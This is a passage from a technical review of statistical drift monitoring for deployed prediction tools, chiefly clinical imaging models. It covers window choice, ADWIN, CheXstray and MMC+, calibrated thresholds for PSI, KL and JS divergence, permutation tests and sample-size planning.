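A window can cover a set time, such as 30 days, or a set number of cases, such as 250. Windows of a set time match seasons and staff rotas, but they hold fewer cases in quiet months, when a constant threshold will produce more false alarms. If weekend patients differ from weekday patients, a window of whole weeks works better than one of 30 days, which includes two days of the week five times and the other days four times.

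Windows with a fixed number of cases keep sampling noise roughly constant, but the time they cover can range from a day at a large hospital to months at a small clinic. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) describes a multisite monitor that can either wait for a full window or process each case as it arrives. A site that waits for full windows needs a separate warning for missing data, because a broken connection to the scanner looks the same as a month with few cases.

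Windows can be separate, so that each case counts once, or they can overlap. With separate monthly windows, a change on the second of the month goes unexamined until the month ends. A 30-day window that the monitor recomputes every day can raise an alert sooner, but only if the change is large. Ten days after a sudden change, a third of the cases in the window are new, so the average rate has moved a third of the way and the divergence is about a ninth of its eventual value. (Longer windows reduce noise but add to this delay, as *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes for satellite images.)

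When a 30-day window moves forward one day at a time, consecutive windows share 29 days, so one unusual weekend can affect a month of checks. Pullu and colleagues point out that comparing every window with the same fixed reference also makes the checks dependent, even when the windows don't overlap. Ten alerts in a row are therefore much weaker evidence of drift than ten independent alerts.

### Two-window detection and adaptive windows

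Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, combined a fixed reference with automatic resets. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the first cases as the reference window and the next ones as the current window.
2. When a new case arrives, move the current window forward by one case and leave the reference where it is.
3. Compute the distance between the two windows and report a change if it exceeds a threshold.
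4. After a report, discard both windows and start again with the cases that follow.

The algorithm runs several pairs of windows at once, because small windows detect large, sudden changes and large windows detect small, lasting ones. The experiments used windows of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 cases.

To set each threshold, they simulated many streams of n cases without any change, recorded the largest distance in each, and chose the value that only a fraction p of the streams exceeded. For one pair of windows, the probability of a false alarm in the first n cases is then at most p, however many times the algorithm checks. With n = 50,000 and p = 0.05, the four pairs together gave an average of 0.6 to 1.8 false alarms per two million unchanged cases, depending on the statistic. At 250 cases a week, 50,000 cases would take nearly four years to collect.

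The guarantee requires independent cases, so it doesn't cover repeated scans of the same patient. It also holds only for certain statistics, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. These statistics depend on the order of the scores and not on their exact values, so one simulation works for any continuous distribution. Kifer and colleagues knew of no such general guarantee for JS divergence. A team that uses JS with fixed categories can still set a threshold by simulating from the category shares in its own reference data, but that threshold applies only to those shares. Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues used KL divergence for the same task, including with categorical data, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*.

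A test with a low false-alarm rate can still miss real changes. In a stream with 99 changes in the spread of the values, a statistic that Kifer and colleagues designed to be sensitive to changes in rare ranges of values detected 86 on time. At the same setting, the Wilcoxon test, which mostly responds to shifts in the middle of a distribution, detected none on time.

Automatically replacing the reference after an alert is risky in a clinic. If a scanner fault causes the alert, the algorithm uses the faulty period as its next reference and raises no more alerts while the fault lasts. A hospital can use the same detection rule but require someone to approve each new reference.

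Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, removed the need to choose a window length. Their method, ADWIN, tracks the average of a stream of values between 0 and 1, such as risk scores or yes-or-no flags. It adds each new value to a single window, then splits the window at different points into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a threshold at any split, ADWIN drops the oldest values and checks again. The window grows while the average is stable and shrinks after a change.

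For an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁, the strict threshold is

ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)],

where n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and δ is the error probability that the user chooses. If the true average has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shortens it at a given check is at most δ. If the true averages of two parts differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. Both guarantees assume that the values are independent.

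With δ = 0.002, the default in Menelaus, a Python library for drift detection, and 1,000 older cases at a 10% recall rate, a jump to 30% exceeds the threshold after about 225 new cases. A jump from 5% to 11% would need about 4,650 older cases and as many new ones. The strict formula needs this many because it allows for the largest possible variance, whereas a flag that is positive in 5% of cases varies much less. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a formula that uses the observed variance and needs fewer cases, but it relies on a normal approximation. Menelaus leaves the strict formula off by default. Its documentation also states that changes are detected with probability at least 1 − δ, without mentioning that the change has to be large enough.

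ADWIN can detect slow drift because its window keeps growing until the old and new parts differ clearly. It then discards the old part, so measuring the total change since deployment still requires storing a fixed reference. ADWIN also tracks only the mean. If a tool starts giving more very low and very high scores, the mean may stay the same while JS divergence rises.

### CheXstray and MMC+

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) built *CheXstray*, one of the best-known monitors for medical images, and tested it on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They used 2013 as the fixed reference and replayed 2014 day by day. Each day the monitor collects the examinations from the previous 30 days, and it skips the window if there are fewer than 150 examinations. It compares three kinds of data with the reference: information stored with each image, such as the patient's age and the viewing angle;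 a numerical summary of the image's appearance; and the model's scores for ten findings.

The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for continuous values and a chi-squared statistic for categories. Since both depend on sample size, it draws 2,500 examinations from the window with replacement, computes the statistics, repeats this 20 times and averages the results. It then standardizes each measure using its mean and standard deviation over windows from the reference period, and computes a weighted sum, giving more weight to measures that correlated more strongly with the model's accuracy on validation data. The sum falls as the data move away from the reference.

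In one experiment, the researchers added side-view X-rays, which the model had not learned to read. The model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it, fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the monitor's total fell to about −4. With only side views, the AUROC fell to about 0.75 and the total to about −8. *Monitoring AI solutions in healthcare* (Lungren, Tarapov and colleagues, 2022) explains that hospitals route images using stored information that is often inconsistent, and that a routing error in an automated system may go unnoticed.

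Another experiment replaced the stream with cases that were difficult for the model, and the total again fell along with accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had set the weights using difficult cases selected in a similar way. Drawing 2,500 examinations from a window of 150 puts windows of different sizes on the same scale, but it adds no information and hides how uncertain the small windows are.

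The successor, MMC+, corrects this last problem. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested it on 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, with October to December 2019 as the reference. It keeps the 30-day windows and daily checks. For each window W, it draws two random samples, U and V, of the same size from the reference and computes

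distance(U, W) − distance(U, V).

The subtracted term estimates how far apart two samples of that size are when nothing has changed. MMC+ repeats this 20 times and reports the mean with an uncertainty range, which widens when there are few cases.

MMC+ uses the Hellinger distance for categories and the Wasserstein distance for scores and image summaries, rather than KL or JS divergence. The Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ√(cᵢrᵢ)), is nearly equal to the JS distance for small changes. The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far values have moved. MMC+ standardises the results and gives metadata, image appearance and model outputs equal weight, and a higher total now means more drift.

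The alert threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality. It states that a quantity with finite variance exceeds its mean by at least k standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this bound to 1% gives k = √99, which the researchers rounded to 10. The bound holds for any distribution shape, but it is very conservative. If the totals followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.3 standard deviations would give the same 1% false-alarm rate.

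MMC+ rose sharply in March 2020, when COVID-19 changed who was having X-rays and how. There were no false alarms before Massachusetts declared an emergency on 10 March, but MMC+ stayed below the alert level of 10 in 27 daily windows after that date, so the alert came almost four weeks into one of the largest disruptions a hospital could face. The lack of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it would be from 234 independent windows, because the earlier windows overlap so much that they amount to about eight separate months, including the reference period.

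Above the threshold, the model's accuracy became less predictable but did not always fall. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), AUROC stayed within its normal range in 71% of windows below the threshold and 5% of those above it. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the figures were 85% and 81%. The metadata helped explain the cardiomegaly result. From about June 2020, the share of X-rays taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, rose from under 20% to over 40%.

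Merkow and colleagues also reset the reference on 1 January 2021, replacing it with the last three months of 2020, and the drift measure, MMC+, returned to its normal range. They recommend resetting after an audit and any necessary repairs, but they report no repair to the model in their demonstration. Its accuracy for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) had been low since March 2020, and the reset did nothing to improve it.

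## How large the divergence is when nothing has changed

MMC+ corrects each distance by subtracting the distance between two samples of its own reference data. This correction is needed because a divergence is zero only when two lists of shares match exactly, which almost never happens by chance. If a model's scores fall equally often into ten bins, only about one in 42 million windows of 100 cases will hold exactly ten cases in each bin. In every other window, the divergence from the true shares is above zero even though nothing has changed. Since a divergence can't be negative, its average over many windows is also above zero.

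The null distribution is the spread of divergence values that sampling noise alone produces. A JS divergence of 0.01 may lie far out in the tail of this distribution or near the middle, depending on the number of cases and bins.

### How the noise depends on cases and bins

Take a bin with true share pᵢ. In a window of m cases, the observed share varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m. The bin's term in the chi-squared distance is the squared error divided by pᵢ, so it averages (1 − pᵢ)/m. Adding this up over r bins gives (r − 1)/m, because the shares sum to 1. PSI is close to the chi-squared distance when differences are small, so this is also the expected PSI against a very large reference. The shares themselves have dropped out, and only the number of bins and the number of cases remain. If the reference is itself a sample of n cases, its errors add to those of the window, and the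 expected PSI becomes

(r − 1) × (1/n + 1/m).

The shape of the null distribution is known as well. As both windows grow, the three quantities

nm/(n + m) × PSI,  2nm/(n + m) × KL,  8nm/(n + m) × JS

each approach the chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of r − 1 squared, independent standard normal variables. The multipliers 1, 2 and 8 undo the constants by which the measures differ for small changes, and they assume natural logarithms.

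The calibration for PSI comes from work that began with Yurdakul's 2018 dissertation, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*. Yurdakul and Naranjo published the two-sample result in 2020, and Ba extends it to other divergences. The version for a fixed reference is older, and Potgieter and colleagues trace it to a textbook by Kullback.

In the earlier example with four score bins, 1,000 reference cases and 200 current ones, the formulas convert the KL divergence of 0.039 to 13.0, the JS divergence of 0.0090 to 12.1 and the PSI of 0.073 to 12.2. With three degrees of freedom, chance alone produces values above 7.8 in 5% of comparisons and above 12 in fewer than 1%, so all three measures indicate a real change. The 20-case window with an empty top bin had a larger JS divergence, 0.022, but this converts to only 3.4, and chance alone produces a value at least that large about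 a third of the time.

The table gives the noise for ten bins and a very large reference.

| Cases in window | Expected PSI | PSI that chance exceeds in 5% of windows | Expected JS divergence | Expected JS distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.338 | 0.0225 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 0.0113 | 0.103 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0.0056 | 0.073 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.0023 | 0.046 |

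When there is no drift, the JS distance falls slowly as the window grows, because it is the square root of the JS divergence. A team has to quadruple the window to halve the distance. With a window of about 110 cases, the distance is typically close to 0.1.

These figures depend on the choice of reference. Comparing each month with the one before makes n = m, which doubles the expected divergence relative to a very large reference. Averaging over earlier months reduces this increase. If monthly volumes are equal, the mean of the previous six months adds only a sixth, and an exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.2 adds a ninth.

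### What fixed cut-offs do at different window sizes

The PSI cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 come from Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Potgieter and colleagues point out that Lewis did not tie them to a sample size or a defined amount of change. Alibaba Cloud's *Population Stability Index* still uses them, counting a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate change and a higher one as significant. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* puts moderate drift at 0.1 and severe drift at 0.2, and adds that PSI tends to increase with sample size. When nothing has changed, however, PSI tends to decrease as sample size grows.

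The open-source monitoring library Evidently sets a default threshold of 0.1 for PSI, KL divergence and JS distance, according to Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*. JS distance is the library's default measure for categorical data when the reference is large. The chi-squared result gives the chance of a false alarm for each measure at this threshold, again for ten bins and a very large reference.

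| Cases in window | KL ≥ 0.1 | PSI ≥ 0.1 | JS distance ≥ 0.1 | PSI ≥ 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 35% | 83% | 91% | 19% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 35% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 200 | under 0.001% | 1.8% | 6.7% | under 0.001% |
| 500 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

With 100 cases in the window and ten classes, switching from KL divergence to JS distance while keeping the default threshold of 0.1 raises the false-alarm rate from about 1.8% to 53%, or to 78% if the software uses base-2 logarithms. The number of classes matters about as much. With the same window and JS distance threshold, the false-alarm rate falls from 53% with ten classes to 9% with five and 0.5% with two.

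Another problem is that Evidently AI chooses its method by the size of the reference dataset. Up to 1,000 cases, it runs a significance test at the 5% level, which takes both sample sizes into account. Above 1,000, it compares a distance with a threshold of 0.1. But once the reference is large, nearly all the noise comes from the current window. For example, if a hospital has a ten-class model and 100 cases in its current window, extending the reference from 900 to 1,100 cases raises the false-alarm rate from about 5% to about 60%, even though more reference data should make the monitor more reliable.

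Potgieter and colleagues checked the usual PSI cut-off by simulation. For each setting, they drew a million datasets from a population divided equally among the bins. The table shows how often PSI reached 0.25 with ten bins.

| Cases | No change | Real change, true PSI 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.86% | 25.1% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 4.3% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

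An unchanged population of 50 triggers the rule more than five times as often as a changed population of 200, so whether the rule is triggered depends at least as much on the size of the portfolio as on changes in it. The simulated rates for an unchanged population are higher than the 19% and 0.3% that the chi-squared result gives for 50 and 100 cases, because PSI has a heavier upper tail in small samples.

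Instead of a fixed threshold, Yurdakul and Naranjo use (1/n + 1/m) times the chi-squared critical value, where n and m are the sample sizes. For ten bins and a 5% false-alarm rate, the critical value is 16.9, so the threshold is 0.338 for two windows of 100 cases and 0.034 for two windows of 1,000. The familiar 0.10 is correct for a window of 169 cases against a very large reference, for two windows of 338, and for few other combinations of sample sizes.

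### Very large windows

With many cases, a fixed cut-off fails in the other direction. In Ba's chatbot example, PSI is 0.036 and the customary reading is "little change". The calibrated threshold for two weeks of 5,000 messages is 0.0038, about a tenth of that. (Ba gives a second example with the same moral, but it contains an error. The stated PSI is 0.061, while the counts give 0.20, which the old rule would have flagged as moderate.)

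Calibration controls false alarms but doesn't prevent alerts about harmless changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose share of male customers goes from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. PSI is just 0.0001, but a difference this large would occur by chance only 0.15% of the time. A calibrated test would usually conclude, correctly, that the share has changed, but the bank doesn't need an alert about a change this small.

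This double meaning probably explains some odd advice in software manuals. An old version of NannyML's *Univariate Drift Detection*, which documents another monitoring library, warned that the JS distance may raise false alarms on small samples. NannyML's newer *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* lists "false positives" as a drawback of the chi-squared and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, even though those tests adjust for sample size. The complaint is fair if it is about real but trivial changes in large datasets. But a reader with 80 cases a month could easily mistake it for a reason to prefer an uncalibrated distance.

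Potgieter and colleagues deal with trivial changes by testing whether any share has moved by more than a tolerance δ, rather than whether the shares have moved at all. They work out the largest chi-squared distance that changes within the tolerance could produce, then set the threshold high enough that this distance plus noise rarely exceeds it. With ten equal bins and 500 cases, the ordinary 5% threshold is 0.034. Tolerating shifts of up to two percentage points in every bin raises it to about 0.09.

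Their advice on choosing δ undoes part of the benefit, though. They recommend making δ proportional to the sampling error of a share, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. In a very large sample, δ becomes tiny and alerts about trivial changes return. A hospital would do better to fix δ in percentage points, based on the size of shift its clinicians would care about.

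### How well the formulas hold up

The chi-squared result is exact only in the limit of large windows. Ba tested it at finite sizes by drawing 10,000 pairs of samples from one distribution with five categories and counting how often the calibrated PSI test raised an alert at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The rate was 5.8% with 100 cases in each window, 5.1% with 500 and 5.0% with 1,000. Ba obtained the same rates for the G-test, a likelihood-ratio test of whether two samples share a distribution. These rates also apply to a test based on JS divergence, because with two windows of equal size m, the G statistic is exactly 4m times the JS divergence.

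Ba also simulated the common mistake of using the formula for a known reference to compare two samples, such as this month and last month. The known-reference formula multiplies PSI by m, while the two-sample formula multiplies it by nm/(n + m). When the windows are equally large, the second factor is m/2, so the mistake doubles the statistic. In the simulation, this raised the false alarm rate from the nominal 5% to 33% with 100 cases per window and to just under 32% with 1,000. The theory predicts 31.5%.

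Ba's figures for unequal windows are less trustworthy. Ba reports a rate of about 18% both when the current window has half as many cases as the reference and when it has twice as many. The formula gives about 18% for the smaller window but 53% for the larger one, because the wrong multiplier is three times too big for the larger window.

A common rule of thumb, which Ba repeats, is that the approximation needs an expected count of at least five in every bin. *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* (2025) compares the exact distribution with its limit for equal bins. It finds that with five or more bins, an expected count of five per bin is more than enough to keep the gap between the cumulative curves within 0.02. Staying within that gap requires 77 cases with four bins, 184 with three, and 1,591 with two.

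Whole-number counts explain the last figure better than dependence between the bins, which is the paper's explanation. The statistic for a yes-or-no output depends on a single count, so its distribution rises in steps, and near the centre each possible count has a probability of about 0.8/√m. That probability falls to 0.02 at almost exactly 1,591 cases. Many clinical tools give yes-or-no outputs, so the exception applies to much of medicine. A team monitoring such a tool can use exact binomial probabilities instead.

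### A month of false alarms

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated daily drift monitoring with fixed thresholds. The data were a census extract with 14 features per person, a standard benchmark for predicting income. On each of 30 simulated days, the monitor compared a random batch from the data with the full set, so every alarm was false. The monitor checked the model's inputs, but the arithmetic is the same for outputs. PSI used ten equal-frequency bins and a threshold of 0.2. Singh repeated each run with five random seeds.

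The table compares the average number of alarm days with the number the chi-squared result predicts, for a single feature and for a monitor that raises an alarm if any of 14 independent features crosses the threshold.

| Batch size | Alarm days out of 30 (Singh) | Predicted, one feature | Predicted, any of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30.0 | 10.5 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
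| 200 | 1.6 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Singh does not state how the 14 PSI values combine into one daily alarm. If one feature is enough to trigger it, the theoretical and simulated results agree at 50 cases but differ at larger numbers. The heavier tail of PSI in small samples explains only a little of the difference.

Sparse bins are the most likely reason for the rest. Equal-frequency bins can't hold equal numbers of cases when one value dominates a feature, and in this census extract most people were born in the United States and have no capital gains. A category that holds 2% of the reference will be missing from 13% of batches of 100, 5% of batches of 150 and 2% of batches of 200. If the software replaces the zero with one in a million, the missing category adds 0.198 to PSI, which is almost enough to reach the threshold on its own. A few such categories spread over 14 features would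 produce alarms almost every day with batches of 100 and very few with batches larger than 200.

Singh concludes that PSI is suitable only for batches of more than about 200 cases, but that figure is specific to this dataset, threshold and number of features. For one output with well-filled bins and a threshold of 0.2, the chi-squared result gives a false-alarm rate of 5% at 47 cases with five bins, 85 with ten and 151 with twenty.

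The comparison with other detectors in the same study needs more caution. Singh also ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test and two methods that compare all features at once, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD). Singh reports results for each at the ordinary 5% level and with a Bonferroni correction, which divides that level by the number of tests. Singh writes in the main text that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but in the appendix the corrected and uncorrected counts are identical for every method at every batch size.

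The stated significance levels are also inconsistent with the number of tests. Singh gives the corrected level as about 0.007 for 14 features, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036, and 0.007 would be right for seven features. MMD and LSDD each test all features together once a day, so they needed no correction.

The uncorrected counts are also too low. A 5% test run once a day should raise 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 KS tests should raise about 15 if they are independent. Averaged over the ten batch sizes, KS raised 0.22, MMD 0.18 and LSDD 0.34. Tied values make the KS test raise too few alarms, which may explain some of its shortfall. MMD and LSDD got their p-values (the probability that chance alone gives a result at least as extreme as the observed one) from 100 random reshufflings of the data. At a level of 0.007, such a test raises an alarm only when the real data look more extreme than all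 100 reshufflings. This happens by chance about once in 101 days, or 0.3 times in 30, which is close to what both methods show in the rows marked as uncorrected. The corrected and uncorrected rows probably both contain results for the stricter level. If so, Singh's ranking compares PSI at its usual setting with other methods at a much stricter one, and it is poor evidence that KS is the more reliable detector.

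### Setting a threshold by simulation

When counts are small, the chi-squared formula can be inaccurate, and a team can simulate the null distribution instead. For example, if a clinic's yes-or-no tool has a known recall rate of 10% and its window holds 20 cases, the formula puts the 5% threshold for JS divergence at 0.024, but the actual false-alarm rate at that threshold is 13%. Most of these false alarms come from windows with no recalls, which occur 12% of the time and have a JS divergence of 0.036, higher than the 0.032 for a window with six recalls. No other threshold gives a rate close to 5%, and just above 0.036 the rate drops to 0.2%. If the clinic mainly worries about too many recalls, it can count them directly and raise an alert at five or more, which happens by chance in 4.3% of windows.

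For more than two categories, du Pisanie and colleagues give a procedure that works with any divergence. Statisticians call it a parametric bootstrap.

1. Take the reference shares and the number of cases m in the current window.
2. Draw m imaginary cases at random according to those shares, and compute the divergence of their shares from the reference.
3. Repeat this many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the results from smallest to largest.
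5. For a 5% false-alarm rate, use the value at position 9,500 as the threshold.

The simulation must treat empty bins exactly as the live monitor does. With 1,000 repetitions, the actual false-alarm rate of a threshold set for 5% is typically off by 0.7 percentage points, and 10,000 repetitions reduce that error to 0.2. The clinic can run the simulation once for each likely window size and keep the thresholds in a table.

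This bootstrap treats the reference shares as exact. At a clinic whose reference is also small, a permutation test is safer.

1. Compute the divergence between the reference window and the current window.
2. Put all n + m cases together, shuffle them, and deal them out again into groups of n and m.
3. Compute the divergence between the two shuffled groups.
4. Repeat this B times and count the number b of shuffles whose divergence is at least as large as the real one.
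5. Compute p = (b + 1)/(B + 1), and raise an alert if p is at or below the chosen level.

If nothing has changed, the real division into earlier and later cases is no more likely than any other shuffle to produce a large divergence. Suppose the current window has six recalls among 20 cases. If the recall rate is known to be exactly 10%, six or more would occur by chance 1.1% of the time. But if the 10% is an estimate from 60 reference cases, six of them recalls, then shuffling all 80 cases puts six or more of the 12 recalls into the window 4.0% of the time. The same six recalls are then considerably weaker evidence of a change, because the reference rate may have been too low by chance.

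The ones added in step 5 count the real arrangement among the shuffles. Without them p can be zero, which is wrong (*Permutation p-values should never be zero*, 2016) because an arrangement that has occurred can't have a probability of zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that, under certain conditions, including the original arrangement makes the test's false-alarm rate exact for suitable levels. When divergences are tied, as in most tables of counts, the test tends to raise fewer false alarms than the chosen level allows. Du Pisanie and colleagues' formula for bootstrap p-values lacks the added ones, so a team that uses it should include them.

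The smallest p-value a permutation test can produce with B permutations is 1/(B + 1). With Singh's 100 permutations it is 0.0099, so a correctly computed test could not have raised an alarm at a threshold of 0.007, and the alarms in the corrected rows must come from p-values of zero. A test at the intended level of 0.0036 needs at least 279 permutations.

Software such as the Alibi Detect library can do the shuffling. Its documentation, Seldon's *Drift Detection*, presents two-sample tests as the way to separate drift from natural randomness, and covers model outputs as well as inputs. All such tests assume that the items they shuffle are independent. If every patient contributes two scans that always get the same score, the score distribution from 100 scans is as noisy as one from 50 independent scans, and the expected PSI doubles. A test allows for this only if it keeps each patient's scans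 together when shuffling. Days when one unusual clinic session fills half the list need a similar remedy, such as shuffling whole sessions.

The false alarm rate of a simulated threshold also applies only to a single check of a single output. Checking every week, or checking several outputs at once, raises the chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold that rarely gives false alarms may also miss most real changes if the window is too small.

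## How window length and sample size set sensitivity and delay

A threshold taken from the null distribution controls false alarms. A test's power is the probability that it raises an alert when a change of a given size has occurred. Power depends on the size of the change and on how many cases the windows hold. With the same windows and threshold, a test may catch a tripling of the recall rate nearly every time but hardly ever catch an increase of one fifth.

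### The smallest change worth detecting

Planning starts with the smallest change the team would want to know about. *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, writes this change as δ, the difference between the usual share and the changed one. The team has to choose δ based on its practical needs, because it can't be derived statistically. Suppose a tool flags 5% of 200 scans a day, and a radiologist reads those ten the same afternoon. If the department could cope with 12 flagged scans a day but not 16, it could tolerate a rise to 6% but not to 8%, so δ is three percentage points.

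The team also has to choose a false-alarm rate and a level of statistical power. Ba suggests 80% power normally and 95% when missing a change would have very serious consequences.

A team can use the same calculation to interpret a lack of alerts. Ba advises treating the absence of an alert as uninformative if the monitor's power to detect the smallest relevant change is below 80%. A monitor with a window of 200 cases would detect the rise from 5% to 8% less than half the time, so a month without alerts is weak evidence that the rate is still 5%.

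### How many cases a divergence test needs

Ba gives a planning rule for comparing two samples. Let D be the true divergence the team wants to detect, n the number of reference cases and m the number of current cases. Chance errors in the two windows give the measured divergence a standard error of √(V₁/n + V₂/m), where V₁ and V₂ depend on the two distributions. (For KL divergence with the reference first, V₁ is the variance of ln(rᵢ/cᵢ) over reference cases and V₂ the variance of rᵢ/cᵢ over current cases.) The rule requires D to be at least c standard errors, where c is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. Squaring and solving for m gives

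m ≥ c²nV₂ / (nD² − c²V₁).

In Ba's chatbot example, the team has 5,000 reference messages and wants a 90% chance of detecting a KL divergence of 0.015. With c = 3.24, V₁ = 0.0346 and V₂ = 0.0351, the team needs about 2,418 current messages, or roughly half a week's traffic.

A longer current window can't make up for a short reference, because it doesn't reduce the sampling error in the reference shares. In the formula, V₂/m shrinks towards zero as m grows, but V₁/n stays the same. If c²V₁/n is at least as large as D², the denominator is zero or negative and no value of m satisfies the rule. The chatbot needs more than about 1,600 reference messages before any current window is long enough.

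The rule requires more cases than a monitor needs to raise an alert. It is designed for a Z-statistic, the measured divergence divided by its standard error, which Ba recommends for estimating the size of a change, not for detecting one. Divergence grows with the square of the gap between the distributions, so a 10% error in the gap becomes about a 20% error in the divergence. Requiring the divergence to be 2.8 standard errors above zero is therefore like requiring the gap to be 5.6 standard errors above zero, which takes four times as many cases as requiring the gap to be 2.8 standard errors above zero.

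For the calibrated chi-squared test, the requirement is approximately

nm/(n + m) × PSI ≥ λ,

where PSI is the true value after the change. At a 5% level and 80% power, λ is 7.8 for two categories, 11.9 for five and 15.7 for ten. The chatbot has five categories, and 90% power raises λ to 15.4. A KL divergence of 0.015 corresponds to a PSI of about 0.03, so the team needs about 570 current messages instead of 2,418, and a reference of at least 510 or so. A short reference still sets a limit, but a lower one.

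λ increases with the number of categories, so detecting the same divergence takes more cases. Against a very large reference, detecting a true PSI of 0.1 takes about 80 cases with two categories and 160 with ten. Using ten categories is therefore worthwhile when they show at least twice as much divergence as two.

### A positive rate that rises from 5% to 8%

With a yes-or-no output, 8m times the JS divergence from a known baseline is nearly the square of the ordinary test statistic for a proportion, so the standard sample-size formula for proportions serves for both. NIST gives it as

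N ≥ [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]²

for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. Here p₀ = 0.05, p₁ = 0.08 and δ = 0.03. The two square roots are 0.218 and 0.271, the numerator comes to 0.655, and N is about 480. (Ba's rule would ask for about 2,000, the expected factor of four.) An optional correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers adds 1/δ, or 33 cases. Raising the power to 95% takes about 850 cases. A team that cares only about rises can use a one-sided test and manage with about 380.

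Collecting 480 cases takes under three days at 200 cases a day, but about seven weeks at ten a day. The table shows how quickly the required number of cases changes with the size of the rise.

| Positive rate rises from 5% to | Cases needed | At 200 a day | At 10 a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 3,930 | 20 days | 13 months |
| 8% | 480 | 2.4 days | 7 weeks |
| 10% | 185 | 1 day | 19 days |
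| 15% | 53 | a few hours | 5 days |

Halving the change a team wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases it needs. The small clinic can't detect a rise of one percentage point soon enough to be useful, and it would do better to say so in its monitoring plan than to run a monitor for a change that small.

All these figures treat the 5% baseline as known. If it is estimated from a limited reference window, the current window must be larger to compensate for the uncertainty in that estimate.

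| Reference cases | Current cases needed for 5% to 8% | Time at 10 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline known | 480 | 7 weeks |
| 5,000 | 540 | 8 weeks |
| 2,000 | 680 | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1,140 | 16 weeks |
| 600 | 9,500 | 2.6 years |
| 500 | no number is enough | never |

If the two windows are the same size, each needs about 1,060 cases for 80% power. A clinic with ten cases a day that compares one quarter with the next has about 900 in each, so it falls a little short. It can reach 80% power without waiting longer for current cases by adding older quarters to the reference window.

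### How a window dilutes a change

The 480 required cases must all arrive after the change. A sliding window also contains older cases, so the 30-day window described earlier showed only a ninth of the eventual divergence after ten days. In general, when k of a window's m cases arrive after an abrupt change, a small divergence is about (k/m)² of its full value, or about a quarter when half the cases are new.

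The calibrated statistic multiplies the divergence by the window size m, so its expected size k cases after the change is proportional to m × (k/m)², or k²/m. For the same number of new cases, a longer window therefore gives a weaker signal. The k needed to reach a given signal strength grows with the square root of m, so a window four times as long needs about twice as many new cases to respond.

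The next table shows how many cases must follow an abrupt change before a single check has an 80% chance of raising an alert. The baseline is a known 5%, and each window has its own 5% threshold.

| Window | Rise to 15% | Rise to 8% | Rise to 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 cases | 95 | never | never |
| 500 cases | 145 | 490 | never |
| 2,000 cases | 280 | 940 | never |
| 4,000 cases | 395 | 1,320 | 3,970 |

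"Never" means that the power stays below 80% even when every sample in the window is from after the change. The best window for a given change is the shortest one that can detect it when full of such samples. The delay is then about one window. *What Changed?* (2026), a study of how to diagnose types of drift, reports the same delay for its own detector. When labels arrived late, the part of that detector that needs them raised its alert late by the same number of samples.

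A long window can miss a brief fault. Suppose a misconfigured scanner raises the positive rate from 5% to 15% for 100 cases. A 200-case window will probably raise an alert. In a 2,000-case window, the rate peaks at 5.5%, and the chance of an alert is under one in five. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in Toronto hospital data. A 14-day rolling window revealed a shift in April 2020 that a comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier years had missed.

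Longer windows detect slow drift sooner, up to a point. In a clinic with ten cases a day, for example, the positive rate might climb from 5% by half a percentage point a month. If each window is compared with the known baseline, a one-month window reaches 80% power after about eight months, when the rate has passed 9%. A three-month window reaches the same power in under six months, even though it averages over older cases. A six-month window brings no further gain, because the extra lag cancels the reduction in noise.

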